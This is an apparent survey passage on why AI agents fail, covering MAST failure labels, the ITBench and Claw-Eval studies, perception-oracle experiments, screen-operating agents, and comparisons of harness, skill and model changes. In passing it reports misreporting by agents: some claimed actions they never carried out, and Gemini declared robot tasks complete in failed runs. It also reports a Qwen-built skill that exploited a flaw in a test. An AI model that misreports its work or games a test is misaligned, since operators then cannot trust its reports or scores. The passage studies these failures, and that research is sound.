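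Several of the same researchers made this comparison on a larger scale with IBM. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, where an agent must find the cause of an outage in a company's computer systems from alerts, logs and measurements. They used one agent design with three models and scored each model by recall, roughly the share of true causes that appeared among its few answers. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) covers the same three models and gives the rates of incorrect checking in the last two rows.

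| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect checking, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect checking, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues call a failure mode fatal if it is much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. These include losing the conversation history, drifting off the task, stopping too early and not recognising when to stop. Repeating steps is survivable, and occurred in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. That makes sense for this work, since an engineer also checks the same measurement several times to see whether a service has recovered.

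The article first presents incorrect checking as the strongest predictor of failure and later lists it among the errors from which an agent can recover. Both descriptions could fit because the error is far more common in failed runs, yet half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contain it. "Fatal" is therefore too strong a word for it. An agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has nearly always accepted that diagnosis, so incorrect checking will accompany failure almost by definition. Sebin and colleagues recommend an outside check that refuses wrong answers. This would send the agent back to work, but a model with 12.4% recall would probably still not find the right answer.

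Hard outages could also be a common cause of both bad checks and failed runs, as in the earlier example. The same caution applies to the article's claim that in GPT-OSS-120B's runs, a small early mismatch sets off one error after another. The average of 5.3 failure modes per failed run is consistent with that claim, but equally consistent with a weak model making many unrelated mistakes. The article calls Gemini-3-Flash's failures isolated, but they still averaged 2.6 modes each, so a developer who fixes one mode may find that others remain.

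The ITBench results also show that MAST's group names fit loosely. "Acting differently from one's own reasoning" makes up about two-fifths of MAST's inter-agent group, but Sebin and colleagues found it in 92% of Kimi-K2's failures on ITBench, where the model was working within a single IT agent.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, looked at failures of three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hard tasks. Each model ran in its maker's own harness and in Terminus-2, a plainer harness that all three shared. Two people labelled 200 runs across 12 failure modes, with a kappa of 0.66. A Gemini 3.1 Pro annotator, whose kappa against the human labels was 0.51, then labelled 6,028 runs from 45 benchmarks. The researchers merged the six modes with a kappa below 0.5 into "Others".

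For every model and in both harnesses, the most common failures were wrong factual answers, bugs in the algorithm, and code changes that failed hidden tests. Shi and colleagues read this as a persistent gap in capability, which is plausible. But these three labels describe what was wrong with the final result, while MAST's labels mostly describe how the agents behaved before reaching it. A "wrong factual answer" could result from a misread page, a missing fact or a bad inference. Gemini sometimes began with the right answer, searched the web, and replaced it with conflicting information it found. An annotator could attribute that failure to reasoning, to the search results, or to a harness that made searching so easy.

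Some of these failures may have come from broken tasks rather than from the agent. When the same team had people review the hardest candidate tasks for a new benchmark, the reviewers rejected roughly a third as broken. In one coding task, the hidden tests required identifiers and log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. The 6,028 runs probably included some on such tasks, and the annotators could have counted failures caused by a faulty scorer as capability gaps.

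The harness made a clearer difference once the researchers counted timeouts. On the 82 tasks they kept after review, nine newer or comparable models produced 1,259 failures, of which 453 were timeouts with no answer. On the same tasks, the timeout rate was 42% in Terminus-2 and 26% in the other harnesses. Part of the gap is because Terminus-2 lacks built-in tools for images and the web.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 161 office-type tasks, such as sorting email or coordinating calendars, running each task three times per model. In 648 of the 2,254 combinations of model and task, the model failed all three trials. The researchers read 100 failed runs, agreed on eight failure modes, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign one to each of the 648 combinations.

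| Failure mode | Share of the 648 |
|---|---|
| Acted on an assumption without reading the data supplied | 21.9% |
| Passed a wrong value to a tool, such as the wrong record or recipient | 17.6% |
| Followed the right procedure, but the content fell short | 17.6% |
| Misunderstood the instructions | 15.6% |
| Stopped with required steps never attempted | 14.2% |
| Never got past a tool error | 8.2% |
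| Reported an action it had not carried out | 2.5% |
| Chose a tool that could not do the job | 2.5% |

No failure mode dominates. Agents rarely choose the wrong tool, so most failures come from what the agent knew when it made the call and what it put into the call. Ye and colleagues give no measure of agreement for these labels, and some cases clearly fit more than one. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list holds three people called Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three trials, because messaging any of the three without asking breaks a safety rule. That failure could count as acting on an assumption, passing a wrong recipient or misunderstanding the instructions. It is arguably also a scope violation, which is not on the list.

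The sample also leaves out intermittent failures. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one of three trials on 29.2% of these tasks but all three on only 19.2%, so about a third of the tasks it failed at least once never reached the annotator. Weak models are over-represented for the same reason. Based on the published pass rates, Nemotron 3 Super accounted for about 105 of the 648 combinations and Claude Opus 4.6 for about 31.

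### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Most common labels | Kappa, people | Kappa, model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Repeated steps; acting against own reasoning; not recognising when to stop | 0.88 (15 runs) | 0.77 |
| Sebin and colleagues | Incorrect checking; acting against own reasoning (in the two weaker models) | not reported | not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | Wrong facts; bugs; failed hidden tests | 0.66 (200 runs) | 0.51 |
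| Ye and colleagues | Data not read; wrong values; content short of the mark | not reported | not reported |

The four studies report different results and are better understood as profiles of different systems on different tasks than as measurements of one quantity. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that converse while writing fairly easy programs, and found problems in the conversation. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that defeat the best models, and found gaps in knowledge and reasoning. Neither result is surprising given the choice of systems and tasks, and neither transfers to an operator whose tasks differ.

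The failure categories also depend on the agents' architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private memory and belong to different owners. Its list includes modes with no equivalent in MAST, such as "undiscovered capability". It has no counterpart for three MAST modes that presuppose a shared process, including repeated steps, MAST's most common label. Percentages in later papers may also be unreliable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports how often each mode occurs in its own IT runs, but the figures match MAST's almost to the decimal, so they were probably copied from the original study.

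Labels also vary with the model that assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three further models a multi-agent system's final answer and the correct answer, and found that the models could assign different causes to the same failure even with identical inputs and definitions.

### Looking for the decisive step

Some researchers ask annotators to mark the step where a run went wrong instead of categorizing the failure. This is usually the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. For the refund agent that opened the wrong account, annotators would mark the step where it opened the account and wouldn't have to decide whether it misread the name or reasoned badly.

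Finding the step that caused a failure is hard, especially for models. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure records from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The methods used models from early 2025, and current ones may do better. People can agree reasonably well on the step, at least in coding tasks, as the annotators for *TrajAudit* did.

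Some failed runs have no decisive error. In the refund example with three independent faults, correcting any single step would not have saved a run that contained more than one fault. An annotator who must name a step in such a run will name one whose correction would not have saved it. If an agent succeeds at a task only some of the time, a re-run with a corrected step may succeed by luck, so the experimenter also needs re-runs from the same point without the correction. Even confirming that a step was decisive does not show whether the next model would take the right action there.

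### What an operator can do with the counts

Labels are most useful for deciding which part of a system to examine first. Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev on the same tasks with the same model, but 1.56 times as many checking failures. A developer of MetaGPT would sensibly start with the checks. A developer who sees Claw-Eval's 2.5% for wrong tool choice has little reason to start by rewriting the tool menu. Rough labels are good enough for this, provided they come from the developer's own system.

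A developer can't predict from the counts how many failures a repair would remove. Claw-Eval's largest category, acting without reading the data supplied, covers about 142 of the 648 combinations. A harness that forces the agent to open every supplied file before it acts might fix far fewer than 142, because the agent could still misread the files or make another error that the first one had masked. It might also fix more, because an agent that passed a wrong value or delivered thin content may have lacked the same data.

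## Experiments that separate perception from reasoning

Two experiments from 2026 gave AI agents correct perception, using oracle substitution, a method Nushi and colleagues had used on captions. This removed about 8% of a smart-home agent's failures and 72% of a navigation agent's.

### A device to switch off and a vase to find

*OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that words alone don't settle, such as "Turn that off" from somebody who is pointing. The agent gets a picture of the room and a sound recording, works out which device the person means, and operates it. It can call perception tools, specialised models that locate people, estimate which way a head is turned, or find where a sound comes from. These tools make mistakes, but in the 1,360 simulated episodes the researchers could replace their output with the true values from the simulator. With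 the true values, the agent, running on Qwen3-Omni-Think, achieved the user's goal in 51.1% of episodes instead of 47.1%. The failure rate fell from 52.9% to 48.9%, so correct tool output would avoid 7.6% of the failures.

In *Stopwatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores an unfamiliar simulated home to find an object such as a flower vase, and must stop within 25 cm of a spot with a clear view of it. A perception model writes a short text for each camera image, listing the objects in view and the rough distance to the goal if it is visible. A separate policy model uses this text and the images to choose the next move. Replacing the perception model's text with correct text raised the success rate over 2,309 episodes from 69.6% to 91.6% and cut failures by 72%, from 703 to 194. The scripted explorer whose routes the policy learned from succeeded in 96.1% of the same episodes.

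The gap exists mainly because the navigation experiment supplied more of the answer than the smart-home experiment did. When a text correctly reports a vase less than half a metre away, the navigation agent has little left to infer before deciding to stop. The smart-home agent received the correct positions of people and sounds, and the direction of people's heads, only if it decided to call the tool. It then still had to infer which device the user meant.

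The two agents also differ in what they must do after perceiving correctly. The navigation agent only has to stop, while the smart-home agent has to operate the device, sometimes on a schedule. The smart-home agent completed the goal in only 72.8% of the episodes where it picked the right device, and in 1.3% of those where it picked the wrong one. If it always picked the right device, and the episodes where it now picks the wrong one are otherwise no harder than the rest, success on the full benchmark would rise from 48.4% to 72.8%, removing 47% of its failures. Perception therefore accounts for 8% of this agent's failures if it means knowing where people and sounds are, and up to about 47% if it means knowing which device the user wants.

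Jung and colleagues improved this agent more by helping it choose what evidence to collect than by correcting its tools' errors. They used 680 practice episodes to build a memory that suggests what kind of evidence the agent should collect next. With this memory and the ordinary, fallible tools, the agent reached 54.1%, which removes 13% of the failures.

### Labels that predicted the repair

In the navigation experiment, the policy reads the same kind of text whether or not the agent's perception is corrected, and it originally learned to act from correct text.

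It also offers a rare chance to check the labelled causes of failures against the effect of correcting them. Liu and colleagues labelled each of the 703 failures by comparing the perception model's text with the truth at the moment that decided the run. In 43% of failures the text was wrong about whether the goal was visible, and in another 26% it underestimated the distance. The researchers also corrected the text in two stages. Correcting the distance wherever the goal was both visible and reported removed 30% of the failures, and correcting the list of objects as well removed a further 43%.

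The labels nearly predicted the effect of each correction, whereas those in Jin and colleagues' experiments predicted little. Two features of the navigation system probably explain this. Its perception has a written output that a program can compare with the truth, so nobody has to infer the cause of a failure. The decision to stop also depends on little besides that output, so few runs contain another fault that would keep the correction from working.

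### Failures that appear after the repair

Correct perception helped less on two other sets of homes. The table gives the number of failures with the perception model's text, then with the correct text.

| | HM3D-OVON | MP3D-OV | HSSD-OV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2,309 | 1,193 | 1,751 |
| Stopped in the wrong place | 509 → 69 | 330 → 14 | 439 → 32 |
| Ran out of steps | 194 → 125 | 268 → 296 | 324 → 369 |
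| All failures | 703 → 194 | 598 → 310 | 763 → 401 |
| Avoidable share | 72% | 48% | 47% |
| Failures of the scripted explorer | 91 | 289 | 325 |

In MP3D-OV and HSSD-OV, more runs hit the 500-step limit after the repair than before it. Stopping early at the wrong object had masked some search failures. After the repair, the agent keeps searching in those cases, and sometimes the search fails. The scripted explorer also fails often in these homes, mostly because it runs out of places to look or steps to take, so better perception can't be expected to remove those failures.

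The share of failures that correct perception removes also depends on the scorer. HM3D-OVON's official scorer can reject a stop at a couch because the scene's annotation calls it a "sofa". Under official scoring on all 3,000 episodes, correct perception raises success from 53.9% to 72.6%, which removes only 41% of failures. When Liu and colleagues merged the synonyms and dropped the 23% of episodes affected by annotation errors, that share rose to 72%. The scripted explorer succeeds in only 72% of episodes under official scoring, so many of the apparent failures that remained with correct perception were probably valid stops.

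These shares assume perfect perception, which no available model provides. To see what an existing model would achieve, the researchers supplied the true distance to the goal and let different models list the objects. The success rate was 78.6% with their own perception model, 81.4% with GPT-6 Astra, and 91.1% with the correct lists. Switching to Astra removed 13% of the failures, while using the correct lists removed 58%. Astra also took about nine times as long per step, even on its fastest service.

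A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, reduced success to 72.9%, even though it noticed the goal in 90% of the images that contained it, compared with 78% for the researchers' own model. Luna also reported more objects that were not in the annotations, and the resulting false stops outweighed the benefit of missing fewer goals. Detecting more goals can therefore increase failures if false detections also rise.

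### Agents that operate screens

Researchers who build agents for computers and phones have reached conflicting conclusions about how much perception matters. Such an agent looks at a screenshot, decides to press "Submit", and must then find the button's coordinates. Many systems use one model, the planner, to choose the action and another, the locator, to find the button, so an experimenter can change either one and keep the other.

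Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MMBench-GUI*, used GPT-4o as the planner on 719 tasks that each involve a single application. When GPT-4o also located the screen elements itself, it completed 9.35% of the tasks. In a separate test, it hit the right element only 2.87% of the time. The researchers then kept GPT-4o as the planner but used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to locate elements. This small model, trained on screens, hit the right element 64% of the time. Success rose to 26.60%, so the avoidable share of failures was 19%. A stronger planner with the same locator added only 3.58 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that locating elements is the primary bottleneck.

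Their evidence about planning is thin. The 3.58 points match the difference between UI-TARS-1.5-7B both planning and locating (23.02%) and the same model locating while GPT-4o plans (26.60%). A model trained to operate screens may plan such tasks nearly as well as GPT-4o, in which case the comparison hardly varies planning ability. They also describe success as rising almost linearly with locating accuracy, but their published results with GPT-4o as planner cover only two levels of accuracy, about 3% and about 65%, which are too few to show whether the rise is linear. Even with the best locator, 73% of the tasks failed.

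*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the planner, the agent completed 56.9% of tasks with UI-TARS 7B as the locator, 58.4% with the small version of the newer Holo1.5, and 60.1% with the large version. Replacing the worst locator with the best removed 7% of the failures.

Differences in starting accuracy explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues started with a locator that had very low accuracy and ended with a UI-TARS model. Andreux and colleagues started with a model from the UI-TARS family and could only improve on it. Surfer 2 also has a model that checks the result and can send the agent back to work, so a missed click doesn't necessarily make the run fail.

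Results on two other benchmarks, AndroidWorld (tasks on a phone) and WebVoyager (tasks on live websites), show that the share also depends on what else is going wrong.

| Tasks | Planner | Change of locator | Success | Avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench-GUI, one application | GPT-4o | GPT-4o to UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 9.35% → 26.60% | 19% |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UI-TARS 7B to Holo1.5 72B | 56.9% → 60.1% | 7% |
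| AndroidWorld | o3 | UI-TARS to Holo1.5 | 81.9% → 87.1% | 29% |
| WebVoyager | o3, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out the subtasks | UI-TARS 7B to Holo1.5 7B | 94.7% → 97.1% | 45% |

Better locating raised scores by 2 to 5 points in each of the last three rows, but the avoidable share of failures ranges from 7% to 45%. On OSWorld, the agent fails for many other reasons. On WebVoyager, it rarely fails, and bad clicks cause much of the failure that remains. An improvement that looks minor on hard tasks could therefore remove nearly half the remaining failures of an agent that is already reliable.

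These shares are uncertain. The gains come to about 12 tasks on OSWorld, 6 on AndroidWorld and 14 on WebVoyager. Andreux and colleagues report that small changes in prompt wording moved accuracy by 5–10%, more than the gains on OSWorld and WebVoyager and about the same as the gain on AndroidWorld. They also work for H Company, which makes Holo1.5.

A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that planning and the harness matter a good deal once an agent can locate screen elements passably well. GPT-4o with a UI-TARS locator completed 23% of the single-application Linux tasks that Wang and colleagues took from OSWorld. Surfer 2, also with a UI-TARS locator, completed 57% of OSWorld, which includes harder tasks across several applications. The harnesses and step limits also differed, so the planner alone may not explain the 34-point gap, but the gap is far larger than any gain from replacing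 one competent locator with another. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o's very poor perception in particular is a poor guide to current models.

### Perception tools and a better model together

Better perception tools and a better model may fix some of the same failures. *Robo-Harness K1* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same 60 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were each run first with camera images only, then with a harness that measures depth, marks objects and proposes grasps when the model requests them.

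| Failures in 60 tasks | Camera images only | Perception harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 4 |

Of Gemini's 50 failures, the harness alone removes 33 (66%), the better model alone removes 28 (56%), and the two together remove 46 (92%). Leaving aside the few tasks that an improvement broke, at least 33 + 28 − 46 = 15 of the failures would have been prevented by either change alone. Those 15 could reasonably be attributed to either perception or the model.

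The harness removes a larger share of Astra's failures (18 of 22, or 82%) than of Gemini's (66%). Li and colleagues stress that the weaker model gains more from the tools, which is true in percentage points (55 for Gemini and 30 for Astra). If the harness and the stronger model reduced failures independently, the harness would leave 34% of Astra's 22 failures, or between 7 and 8. It left 4, which is slightly better than independence predicts, but a difference of three or four tasks is weak evidence.

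Not all of this gain comes from perception, because the experiment compared complete interfaces. The new harness also changes how the robot moves and what the model can look up about earlier steps. Still, the largest gains were on the tasks that depend most on spatial relations, where Gemini's success rate rose from 5% to 75% and Astra's from 45% to 90%.

As in the navigation experiment, other faults appeared once the agent could see. In one failed run, the measurements showed that a plate was 6.7 cm out of position. The arm completed only a fraction of each movement the agent requested, but the agent kept ordering small corrections until time ran out. On a different set of tasks, Gemini with the harness stacked cubes in every trial but succeeded in only 5% of handovers from one arm to the other. The agent had trouble timing one hand's release to the other hand's grip, which better measurements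 of the scene don't fix.

### Taking the customer out of the task

An experimenter can also isolate reasoning by removing another source of difficulty. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the τ-bench shop tests, does this with technical support for mobile phones. In the normal mode, the agent controls the company's systems and a simulated customer controls the phone, so the agent has to ask the customer to check a setting or restart the device. In a mode without the customer, the agent gets a written description of the problem and operates the phone itself. Another mode keeps the customer but gives the agent the correct plan, which removes most of the reasoning but not the conversation.

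Agents succeed less often when they work through a customer than when they work alone. Since the same agent can solve the technical problem alone, the failures that appear only with a customer come from questions the agent didn't ask, instructions the customer misunderstood, or the two losing track of the fault as they talked. Better reasoning might still prevent some of these failures, because working out what another person knows also takes reasoning. Comparing the two modes therefore separates solving a problem from solving it through someone else, but it doesn't fully separate reasoning from communication.

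### Looking, seeing and inferring

Several failures in these experiments don't belong clearly to perception or to reasoning. In *OmniSmartHome*, some users ask for the device "on my left". When the user faces the camera, their left is on the right of the picture, and three of four models failed in over 70% of such cases. They rarely failed when the user faced away. These models can evidently see the user and the devices but don't mirror the directions. An annotator could call this bad spatial perception or bad inference. The sample is small, with the user facing the camera in 12 episodes and facing away in 18.

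Other smart-home agents failed because they didn't gather the evidence they needed. One agent was asked about an alarm that came from a refrigerator and chose the microwave because microwaves often beep, without checking whether either alarm was on. When a user mentioned "my room", agents often picked a device in the room they could see without trying to find out who was speaking. Correct tool output can't help an agent that doesn't call the tool. This may be part of why it removed so few failures, and why a memory that prompts the agent to gather evidence removed more.

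When given only camera images, Gemini also declared the robot's task complete in a third of its failed runs. It may have misjudged where the bowl was, or assumed that the movement it ordered had worked. Both errors lead to the same announcement, so a label based on the run's record can't distinguish them. An experiment can, by giving the agent a correct report of the final state and seeing whether it continues the task.

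When Liu and colleagues had a single model in the navigation agent write down what it saw before choosing a move, its success rate fell from 63.6% of episodes to 50.7%. It also noticed the goal less often than the separate perception model did. Using separate models to write the description and choose the move gave a success rate of 69.6%. At least in this system, making one model report what it saw changed how well it performed, so its reports can't be assumed to show what the original agent would have seen.

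## Experiments that change the model, the harness or one faulty step

An operator can run the same tasks again with a newer model, a richer harness or a correction to one step, and count the failures that disappear. This measures the share of failures that feasible changes would prevent. The results vary widely with the tasks, and some failures disappear by chance.

### The same tasks with a better model, a better harness or both

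The largest of these experiments, by Jin and colleagues, covered 1,872 tasks. They varied the model, the harness, the budget of time and tokens, and the "skill", a written procedure added to the prompt. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, is small enough to run on a local server. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, are generally stronger. They ran each combination three times on every task.

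The two harnesses that matter most here, out of four, both give the agent a standard format for its answers or tool calls, but only the richer one returns error messages and allows up to three retries. The table's baseline is Qwen in the plainer harness without any skill, and the better model is Sonnet 4.6. Scores are out of 100, and each percentage is the share of the missing points that a change recovers.

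| Tasks | Start | Richer harness | Better model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection procedure | 33.9 | 88.6 (83%) | 82.7 (74%) | 100.0 (100%) |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 36.6 | 78.6 (66%) | 85.4 (77%) | 85.6 (77%) |
| Spreadsheet edits | 9.3 | 24.9 (17%) | 49.2 (44%) | 51.1 (46%) |
| Factual questions without sources | 5.1 | 4.7 (0%) | 30.1 (26%) | 29.9 (26%) |

In the first two rows, the harness and the model mostly fix the same failures. Their separate shares add up to 157% for aircraft inspection and 143% for the passage questions. On the passage questions, improving the harness first recovers 66% of the missing points, and improving the model then recovers another 11%. In the reverse order, the model recovers 77% and the harness almost nothing.

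The inspection agent gained so much from the richer harness partly because the plainer one ends the run at the first invalid action. Across all models, about two-fifths of the harness's gain on these tasks came from runs in which the agent had submitted its report before collecting the required readings. A better model avoids much of this failure, but a harness can also prevent much of it by rejecting the report and letting the agent continue. On the passage questions, most of the lost points were for the form of the answer, so neither the 66% nor the 77% measures how well the agent understood the passage.

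The share of failures that the better model removes ranges from 26% to 77% with the same two models and the same harness, so no single figure could summarize even this one experiment.

### Error messages help when there is an error to report

The richer harness works by passing on information about what went wrong, so it helps less when a failure produces no visible error. Jin and colleagues sorted Qwen's failures in the plainer harness by whether the run's own record showed an error, such as a rejected action or a missing answer field. On the passage questions, the richer harness rescued 76.9% of the failures with a visible error and 1.3% of those without. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the figures were 24.2% and 1.5%. In another benchmark, an agent made a payment although a precondition for it had failed. The environment raised no error, so the harness had no information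 to pass on.

An agent may fail to correct its work even when an error is visible. On coding tasks, at least 70% of Qwen's runs produced a visible error, but it repaired at most 2% of them because the test results didn't show what to change. On spreadsheets, it fixed about two-thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook. The other workbooks presumably had further faults that the first error message had masked or that never produced a message.

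The experiment can't separate the value of the message from the value of another try, since the richer harness supplies both.

### Choosing the remedy from the label

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a failure's label can be used to choose the right remedy. Before seeing results, they assigned a remedy to each type of failure: a skill for failures of procedure, the richer harness for execution errors, and a stronger model for faulty reasoning, missing knowledge and needless refusals. For 748 failed Qwen runs, they then compared how the same tasks turned out under each remedy and in an unchanged rerun.

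| Label | Failures | Plain rerun | Skill | Richer harness | Larger budget | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken procedure | 53 | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Execution, wrong record or answer format | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Missing knowledge or refusal ("capability") | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

The percentages are success rates, and the middle row weights six benchmarks equally. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 65.5% of the capability failures, 64.54 points more than the average for the skill, the harness and the budget. On execution failures, the richer harness beat the average of its alternatives by 9.58 points. But that average includes the larger budget, which had almost no effect, and the stronger model did better than the harness. The richer harness is therefore the best single remedy for these failures only if the operator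 has to keep the same model, as the researchers acknowledge.

The 64.54-point gain also covers only a narrow part of what "capability" usually means. All 267 failures come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no sources and no real use of tools. A fixed rule labelled every wrong answer as missing knowledge and every explicit refusal as a failure to judge when to answer. None of the 1,920 labelled failures in the wider analysis is labelled "reasoning", because the researchers dropped the mathematics benchmark where all those labels occurred. The largest experiment of this kind therefore gives no estimate of how many failures better reasoning would remove.

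Its label closest to perception is for acting on the wrong record, document or cell. This label covers only 37 of the 1,920 failures, all from one benchmark. Switching to one of the other three models improved the result in 73% of these cases on average, compared with 8% for switching to the richer harness. This is consistent with models differing in how often they misread things, but 37 cases are weak evidence.

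A failure's label also depends largely on which benchmark it came from. For example, all but one of the 588 labelled spreadsheet failures are execution errors, and all 159 from the passage questions are answer-format errors. A gain on "execution errors" is therefore largely a gain on particular kinds of task. In the two benchmarks with several labels, knowing the label only slightly improved predictions of which remedy would work.

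Some of the labels are probably wrong. An author rechecked 200 labels by reviewing a language model's proposed label for each, and accepted every proposal, so the check wasn't very independent. The proposals matched 119 of 120 original labels on SimpleQA but only 37 of 80 elsewhere. When the researchers simulated errors at these rates, the capability gain fell from 64.54 to 34.8 points, while the execution gain stayed at about 10. The capability gain probably fell so far because each benchmark has equal weight, so a few relabelled failures from other tasks can outweigh hundreds from SimpleQA.

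Only 56.5% of the 3,939 failures received a label, and the rest were harder to fix. Changing the model fixed 30.7% of the labelled failures and 19.4% of the unlabelled ones. The richer harness fixed 16.8% of the labelled failures and 5.4% of the unlabelled ones. Across all 3,939 failures, changing the model fixed about 26% and the richer harness about 12%, so rates based only on the labelled failures overstate both effects.

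In 59.7% of comparisons, no single change led to success. This figure doesn't measure the share of failures beyond repair, because each comparison covered only four changes to a failed run: one randomly chosen skill, one randomly chosen other model, the richer harness and the larger budget. The other model could be weaker than the original, and combinations of changes didn't count. Among the labelled failures, a randomly chosen switch of model improved the result in about 31% of cases, while at least one of the three possible switches improved it in 54%. Part of that difference is luck, because three tries are more likely to produce a success than one.

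### A missing fact that a small model can look up

Jin and colleagues gave Qwen help with 300 of the factual questions to test whether only a better model could remove the failures on them.

| Help given to Qwen | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 263 | 22 |
| Told to answer only from facts it recalls, and otherwise to request a search | 6 | 45 | 249 |
| The same, with three passages supplied on request | 180 | 54 | 66 |
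| Three passages supplied with every question | 216 | 34 | 50 |

Qwen's success rate rose from 5% to 72% when every question came with passages, a 71% reduction in failures. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5.6-sol, without passages, reduced failures by 66% on the same benchmark. These are capability failures, since a better model avoids them, but supplying passages avoids about as many. An operator whose agent lacks facts therefore has little reason to wait for a model that has memorised them.

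The 71% is close to the best that search could achieve, because the passages came from pages that the benchmark's writers had cited for each question. Real searches would often miss those pages. Each arm ran only once, and Qwen graded the answers.

The second row also shows a limit of the avoidable share. Telling the agent to admit what it doesn't know cut wrong answers from 263 to 45, but the failure rate went up because SimpleQA counts a missing answer as a failure too. A customer asking about a refund is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a confident wrong answer. If one error does more harm than the other, the operator needs a separate share for each.

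### Gains and losses when the model changes

The rescue rates in the table of labelled failures are gross gains, because they start from failed runs and leave out tasks that the old model passed and the new one fails. For five benchmarks, Jin and colleagues published enough data to calculate the net gain. They report success rates for Qwen, for the other model, and for an ideal combination that keeps all of Qwen's successes and gives only its failures to the other model. Subtracting Qwen's rate from the combination's gives the share of tasks fixed by switching models, and subtracting the other model's rate from the combination's gives the share lost. Qwen succeeded on 47.5 of every 100 tasks.

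| Replacement for Qwen | Success per 100 tasks | Failures fixed | Successes lost | Gross share | Net avoidable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.8 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60.0 | 22.9 | 10.4 | 44% | 24% |

The two Sonnet models lost roughly two successes for every three failures they fixed, so counting only the fixes overstates their benefit at least threefold.

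Luck inflates both the gains and the losses. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50, and if the operator runs all 100 again, about 25 of those failures become successes and about 25 successes become failures. The gross share is 50%, even though the agent hasn't improved. The net share is correctly close to zero, because the gains and losses roughly cancel.

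Another test by Jin and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Choosing whichever tested change had worked best on each task raised Qwen's success rate from 45.3% to 58.1%. When they chose the change on one run and scored it on the other two, the success rate was 49.2%, so about 70% of the apparent gain was luck in the runs used for choosing.

According to the published scores, nearly all of the net gain in the table comes from SimpleQA, where GPT-5.6-sol answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly and Qwen about 5%. Since SimpleQA is one of five equally weighted benchmarks, this difference accounts for about 12 of the 12.5 points. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the stronger models scored barely higher than Qwen.

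They may still reason better. The runs in this comparison included skills, and Qwen had built the mathematics skill from its own practice runs. One answer option recurs in 53 of the 124 test questions and is correct whenever it appears, and the skill included instructions for when to pick it. Without a skill, in the plainest harness, GPT-5.6-sol scored 52% on this benchmark and Qwen 34%. With the skill and the richer harness, they scored 58% and 57%. A harness that compensates for a weak model leaves less for a better model to fix, even if it does so by exploiting a flaw in the test.

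A harness built around the old model can also make the new one fail. On questions with supporting paragraphs, GPT-5.6-sol scored 62.0% without a skill and 13.6% with a skill optimised on Qwen. The skill led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A correct answer still appeared somewhere in 74% of its responses, compared with 77% without the skill, so its ability to find the answer had barely declined. An operator who upgrades the model but keeps the old prompts might therefore measure a negative avoidable share, even if the new model is better at the task.

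Operators would do better to test both models before switching. Jin and colleagues simulated a policy of running both models on 20 tasks from each benchmark and adopting GPT-5.6-sol only where it scored higher. Averaged over all the skills, this removed 26% of Qwen's failures, compared with 19% for switching everywhere, and the model calls cost 36% less. That cost excludes the work of marking the test tasks.

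### Correcting one type of mistake

Replacing a model changes everything it does. A narrower experiment takes a failed run, corrects one step and lets the same agent carry on.

In 2024, METR reviewed failed runs of a GPT-4o agent by hand. The agent had a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and a way to submit answers, and it attempted 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and machine learning. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 68 of these mistakes (45%) as real limits of the model and 78 (51%) as "spurious", meaning they seemed fairly easy to fix without tailoring the fix to the task. The other 6 (4%) seemed fixable only with task-specific changes that might harm performance elsewhere.

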